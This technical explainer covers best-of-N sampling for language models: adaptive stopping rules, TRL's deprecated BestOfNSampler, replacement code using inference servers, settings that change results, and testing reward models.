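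$$\min\left(\frac{2e^v}{e^v+e^\kappa},\,1\right).$$

A response that reaches the 99th percentile has an acceptance rate of 1, while one 0.2 points below it has a rate of 0.90 and one 2 points below it has a rate of 0.24. The method calculates the Pandora's Box threshold on this scale and adds a safety margin that shrinks as more rewards are collected. The number of samples varies between prompts because the method stops sooner when a prompt's responses all score about the same.

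Kalayci and colleagues tested the stopping rule on 200 prompts with four generators and two reward models, drawing from pools of 960 responses in random order. In one variant, the user sets a target acceptance rate instead of a cost. For targets of 0.75 and above, this variant matched fixed best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer responses. They chose the matching N separately for each prompt, so the saving comes from stopping after lucky draws rather than from shifting responses from easy prompts to hard ones. When both methods used the same average number of responses, the cost-based rule found the higher reward in a little over 54% of comparisons for most cost settings, with ties counted as half.

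The acceptance rate depends on the reward model's scale. In the pools Kalayci and colleagues used, rewards for one prompt typically have a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1. Jacobson and colleagues report a standard deviation of less than 0.01 for ArmoRM. With ArmoRM, even a response three standard deviations below the benchmark would have an acceptance rate above 0.98, so the method would stop almost at once. Users of such a model need to rescale its scores first.

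### Counting the wait

Pandora's Box stopping draws responses one at a time, which gives up most of the benefit of parallel generation. At 14 seconds per response, the speed of the A40 GPU described earlier, 22 consecutive draws take over five minutes. Jacobson and colleagues (November 2026) argue that few online services would double a user's wait to halve the compute. They propose at most two batches, and use the first to decide whether a second is worthwhile and how large it should be. If the best response so far has rank u, a second batch of N responses improves it on average by

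$$\frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}.$$

For example, suppose the first batch's best rank is 0.90, each response costs 0.001 and the wait does not depend on batch size. The best second batch has 27 responses, which add 0.066 of rank and cost 0.027, for a net gain of 0.039 before counting the wait. If the user values a second at 0.002 of rank, the batch is worth drawing only if it is predicted to take less than about 20 seconds. The rule bases this prediction on how long the first batch took, so it stops sooner on a slow server. With a first-batch rank of 0.97, no second batch is worth drawing, however fast the server is.

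Their simulations reuse the pools of Kalayci and colleagues, with a third reward model. If waiting time carries no penalty, the savings for the same reward as best-of-40 are as follows.

| Rule | Average number of responses | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, known distribution | 20.5 | 48.75% |
| Up to two batches, known distribution | 30.0 | 25.0% |
| Up to two batches, estimated distribution | 36.0 | 10.1% |

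Limiting the rule to two batches loses about half of the ideal saving, and having to estimate the distribution loses more than half of the rest. The estimate tends to be too high for the best response in a small batch, so a second batch looks less useful than it is. For two batches of 20, the uncorrected estimate understates the average gain by 58%. Jacobson and colleagues correct for this with a model trained on other prompts. This reduces the average error to 3%, but individual predictions remain uncertain.

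The next table shows how much the rule reduces a combined measure of responses generated and, now, seconds waited, again while matching the reward of best-of-40.

| Effect of batch size on latency | One second costs as much as 10 responses | One second costs as much as 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Partial | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Fully proportional | 14.0% | 28.2% |

The 28.2% applies to a server so full that it generates the responses one after another. Jacobson and colleagues expect a typical server to fall in the middle row, where the rule saves 2.6%. These results assume that the first batch's latency perfectly predicts the second's and that latency varies widely, both of which favor the rule. Jacobson and colleagues have not tested the rule on a live server.

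For a chatbot, a well-chosen fixed N is therefore likely to be nearly as good as this rule, and simpler. The rule is more useful for an overnight job, which can process several hundred prompts in parallel, drawing one response at a time for each. This keeps the GPU busy while letting sampling for each prompt stop at its own threshold.

The 10.1% and the 15% to 35% are not directly comparable, even though they come from many of the same responses. Kalayci and colleagues draw one response at a time and match acceptance rates, which stop rising at the 99th percentile. Jacobson and colleagues allow only two batches and match average reward rank, which keeps rising up to 1. The studies also compare against different values of N. The lower figure therefore does not show that the two-batch method is a worse estimator.

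### Sharing a budget and settling for good enough

AdaBoN, another adaptive method, divides a fixed total budget of responses among the prompts in a workload. As Jacobson and colleagues describe it, it draws a first batch for every prompt, then uses the rewards to decide how many more responses each prompt gets. It needs no extra training, but it only helps when many prompts share a budget. With a single prompt, it always uses the full budget, so it draws as many responses as ordinary best-of-N and takes twice as long.

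Rho and Lee instead generate one small batch of responses at a time and stop once the best response passes a threshold for absolute quality. Reward models usually learn from pairs in which people pick the better response, even if both are bad. Rho and Lee add the option of rejecting both, so that a score above zero means the response is acceptable for that prompt.

With the threshold at zero, this was over 22% faster on average in Rho and Lee's film-review test. For applications where a bad answer could do serious harm, they raise the threshold as the number of responses grows, from 0.26 after 4 responses to 0.75 after 32, because more responses mean more chances of a mistakenly high score. Using two batches of 16 with these thresholds reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. If no response passes, the system can decline to answer or hand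 the question to a person. The method needs training data that includes the reject option, and Rho and Lee simulated theirs with the same sentiment classifier they later used to evaluate the results.

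## What software runs best-of-N sampling, and how is a reward model attached?

Older versions of TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, include a Python class for best-of-N sampling called BestOfNSampler.

### BestOfNSampler in TRL

Hugging Face's *Best of N sampling* lists the inputs:

| Input | Purpose | Default |
|---|---|---|
| model | Generates the responses | Required |
| tokenizer | Converts between text and tokens | Required |
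| queries_to_scores | Takes a list of texts and returns a list of scores | Required |
| length_sampler | Picks a length for the generated text | Required |
| sample_size | Number of responses per prompt, N | 4 |
| n_candidates | Number of top responses to return | 1 |
| seed | Makes a run repeatable | None |
| generation_config | Holds sampling settings such as temperature | None |

The reward model is attached through queries_to_scores, so any function that turns texts into numbers will work.

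The class's generate method accepts one tokenized prompt or a list of them, but processes them one at a time. For each prompt, it generates sample_size responses in one batch, converts them to text, scores them and keeps the best. The default sample_size is 4, so a large GPU is underused at each step, however long the list of prompts. The text passed to the scoring function includes the prompt, because the underlying generation function returns the prompt and the new tokens together. If the reward model expects a conversation, the scoring function has to separate the prompt from the response.

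Hugging Face deprecated the class in version 0.24.0 and announced its removal in 0.25. Hugging Face's *Releases* names the class in the deprecation entry, but the entry for 0.25.0 reads only "Remove deprecated". Importing the class almost certainly fails from that version on. The release notes give no reason for the deprecation. The class may have been a poor fit for a training library, since best-of-N sampling doesn't involve training.

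TRL no longer runs best-of-N sampling, but it can still train a reward model. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the March 2026 release guarantees stability for a small set of trainers, including one for reward models. The library has since reached version 1.13.0, and Hugging Face's *Community Tutorials* lists nothing on best-of-N sampling. The old documentation page is still online, labelled "main version", so it is easy to mistake for current advice.

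Someone who needs to reproduce results from an old tutorial can install version 0.24.0 in a separate environment. For new work, it is better to replace the class with a few lines of code.

### A trap in the old example

The documentation's example uses a sentiment classifier as the reward model and reads the "score" field from its output. By default, the classification tool in Hugging Face's Transformers library returns only the most likely label, and "score" is the probability of that label. A hostile text can therefore get a high score if the classifier assigns a high probability to the negative label.

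| Text | Probability of "positive" | Label returned | "score" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm review | 0.95 | Positive | 0.95 |
| Mixed review | 0.60 | Positive | 0.60 |
| Hostile review | 0.02 | Negative | 0.98 |

Best-of-3 would return the hostile review. To fix this, the program should request the probabilities of all labels (top_k=None) and use the one for "positive".

The problem is milder for a reward model with a single output. The same tool normally converts the reward to a number between 0 and 1, which preserves the order, except that in 32-bit arithmetic every reward above about 17 rounds to exactly 1. Setting function_to_apply to "none" returns the original reward.

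### The replacement

The following pseudocode does the same job with an inference server, a program that loads a model and answers requests for text.

```
responses = generator.sample(prompt, n=16, temperature=1.0,
                             max_tokens=2000)
finished = responses that ended before the token limit
if finished is empty:
    retry with a higher limit, or report failure

texts = [reward_model_format(prompt, r.text) for r in finished]
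scores = []
for batch in split(texts, batch_size=8):
    scores += reward_model.score(batch)

save(prompt, responses, scores)
return the finished response with the highest score
```

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source servers, both accept a parameter n for the number of responses. The responses to one request can share the prompt's KV cache. vLLM stores that cache in small blocks and copies a block only when a response needs to write to it. SGLang keeps the caches of recent prompts in a tree, so later requests that begin with the same text can reuse them.

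Both servers can also run many reward models, usually in a second instance that returns scores instead of text. The commands and supported models change between releases, so users need the documentation for their installed version.

It is easy to format a reward model's input incorrectly. A chat template is the set of markers that separate the user's message from the response, and the template a reward model was trained on may differ from the generator's. With the wrong template, the reward model still returns a score and no error appears. A simple check is to score a few examples with the reward model's own published code and confirm that the server returns the same scores.

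The generator and the reward model may also have different tokenizers, so the same token number can stand for different text in each. The program should convert each response to text and have the reward model's tokenizer process that text. Sun and colleagues' code does this by cutting each response at the generator's end marker, then passing the original prompt and the response text to the scoring function.

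Several prompts can share a scoring batch if the program tracks which prompt each score belongs to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, arranges the rewards in a grid with one row per prompt and one column per response, then takes the highest value in each row. Taking the highest value in the whole grid would wrongly compare rewards between prompts.

### Settings that change the result

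Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. If two continuations have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the second to 1.2%, so it appears on average 0.8 times in 64 responses instead of 6.4. At zero, all N responses are normally the same, so the reward model has nothing to choose between. A higher temperature gives more variety but can also produce more bad responses. The best N may also depend on the temperature, since temperature affects the whole pool of responses.

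Separate runs with the same random seed can produce the same responses. Sun and colleagues generated 960 responses per run with eight processes, each of which produced 120 responses and added its own index, from 0 to 7, to the run's seed. To reach 3,840 responses, they merged four runs with seeds of 0, 8, 16 and 24, which gave all 32 processes different seeds. With run seeds of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the processes would have had only 11 distinct seeds and probably produced only 1,320 distinct responses.

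**Truncated responses.** A response that reaches the token limit may stop mid-sentence, which makes its score no more reliable than a partial reward. Servers report why each response ended, so truncated ones are easy to exclude. But excluding them also favours short answers, so the limit should be high enough that few responses reach it. BestOfNSampler's length sampler is a poor choice if it varies the limit at random.

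Putting the generator and the reward model on one GPU leaves less room for the generator's cache. vLLM also reserves most of the GPU's memory when it starts, so a second server will fail to load unless the user lowers that share. A second GPU avoids both problems but is idle much of the time. If scoring takes a tenth as long as generation, as in the maths experiment described earlier, one scoring GPU can keep up with about ten that generate.

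Most programs return the first of several tied responses. This does no harm if the responses are independent, but low-precision arithmetic can create ties between responses of different quality. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, representable numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so rewards of 8.17 and 8.20 both become 8.1875. Converting the final score to 32 bits helps only if the reward model also computes its last layer at that precision.

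Pass/fail rewards tie far more often. PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, TorchRL, includes a tool that selects the highest-reward responses for training. It selects nothing if all rewards are equal. It also considers only rewards above the median, so if three of four responses pass a test, the median equals the passing score and the tool selects none of them. Skipping a prompt may be acceptable in training, but a program that answers users has to return something. It could break ties with a second reward model or a majority vote.

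Saving every response and score, rather than just the winner, lets a user calculate later what a smaller N would have returned. It also helps to find the cause of a bad answer. If the set contains a better response, the reward model ranked it too low, and if not, the generator failed to produce one. Sun and colleagues' best-of-N code saves all responses with their scores and records generation and scoring times separately.

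Users can also try other selection rules on saved scores without generating new answers. Scorio, a Python library, has a best_of_n function that takes answers that have already been generated and scored, and can return the winner's position and score. The library also offers "majority of the bests", which repeatedly draws m candidates at random from the set, with replacement, finds the best of each draw, and returns the answer that won most often.

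For example, suppose the highest-scoring of eight solutions answers 12, the next three all answer 15, and the other four give various other answers. Best-of-8 returns 12. With m = 3, the answer 12 wins 33% of the draws and 15 wins 54%, so the method returns 15. Where majority voting is possible, this protects against a single mistakenly high score.

### Testing the reward model

Developers often report a reward model's pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the better response a higher score. Best-of-N sampling is a harder test because a good response has to outscore every bad one.

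Suppose the scores of correct and wrong responses follow two bell curves of equal width, and a correct response outscores a wrong one 90% of the time. If one of four responses is correct, it gets the highest score 78% of the time. If one of 64 is correct, the figure falls to 32%, even though the pairwise accuracy is the same.

A better test reuses the independently judged responses needed to choose N. For that N, the user compares three numbers: the accuracy of a random response, the accuracy of the response the reward model picks, and the share of prompts with at least one correct response among the N. If these are 40%, 60% and 80%, the reward model achieves half of the possible gain over random selection. The responses should come from the same generator, at the same temperature, as in real use, because a reward model that does well on other models' responses may do worse on this generator's.

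### The speculative rejection code

Sun and colleagues' repository contains programs for best-of-N sampling and speculative rejection, a custom text-generation engine, sets of test prompts, and scripts for merging and plotting results. The same command runs either method, and for speculative rejection the user adds a flag and sets the rejection rate, α. This rate applies to finished responses as well as unfinished ones, so a finished response with a low score can be dropped.

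The code is set up to repeat the paper's experiments. It processes one prompt at a time and loads the generator and reward model onto the same GPU. It checks both models' names before loading them, so adding a new model may require changes to the code. The installation instructions specify Python 3.10 and a version of FlashInfer, a library of fast GPU routines, built for CUDA 12.1 (2023) and PyTorch 2.3 (2024). Newer GPUs are likely to need newer versions. The win-rate instructions also call merge_json.py, a script that is missing from the repository. A similar script, merge_win_rate.py, may be the intended one.

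The flag also switches between the two generation systems that made the paper's comparison uneven. The best-of-N program already has code for using the custom engine, so a small change would probably be enough to run both methods on that engine and compare them more fairly.

### Why pruning is harder to add to a server

Scoring finished responses requires only their text, so it works with any server. Speculative rejection has to monitor memory during generation, pause all the responses to a prompt and free the caches of those it drops. A client can't control most of these steps through ordinary requests to a server.

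The method also assumes that one prompt has the GPU to itself. Sun and colleagues chose the initial number of responses based on the GPU's memory and the prompt's length. On a shared server, other users' requests take up an unpredictable amount of that memory, so the checks could come at any point in a response. STEP, the pruning method based on hidden states, needed a modified version of vLLM for similar reasons.

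A simpler version can run outside the server and check responses at fixed lengths. For example, a program could request 64 responses of up to 128 tokens, score them, and send the best 32 back to be continued. If every full response has 500 tokens, this generates 20,096 tokens instead of 32,000, or 37% fewer. If the server still has the caches of the 32 responses, it can continue almost at once. Otherwise it has to process their text again, but it can do so in parallel, as with any prompt.

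This version saves less time than tokens, because the remaining 32 responses still need 500 generation steps and the scoring adds a pause partway through. A paid service may also charge for the text the program sends back. With a 200-token prompt, that text comes to about 10,500 input tokens, compared with 11,900 output tokens saved. This version therefore saves money only if output tokens cost enough more than input tokens to cover the extra scoring, or if the provider discounts text it has already processed.
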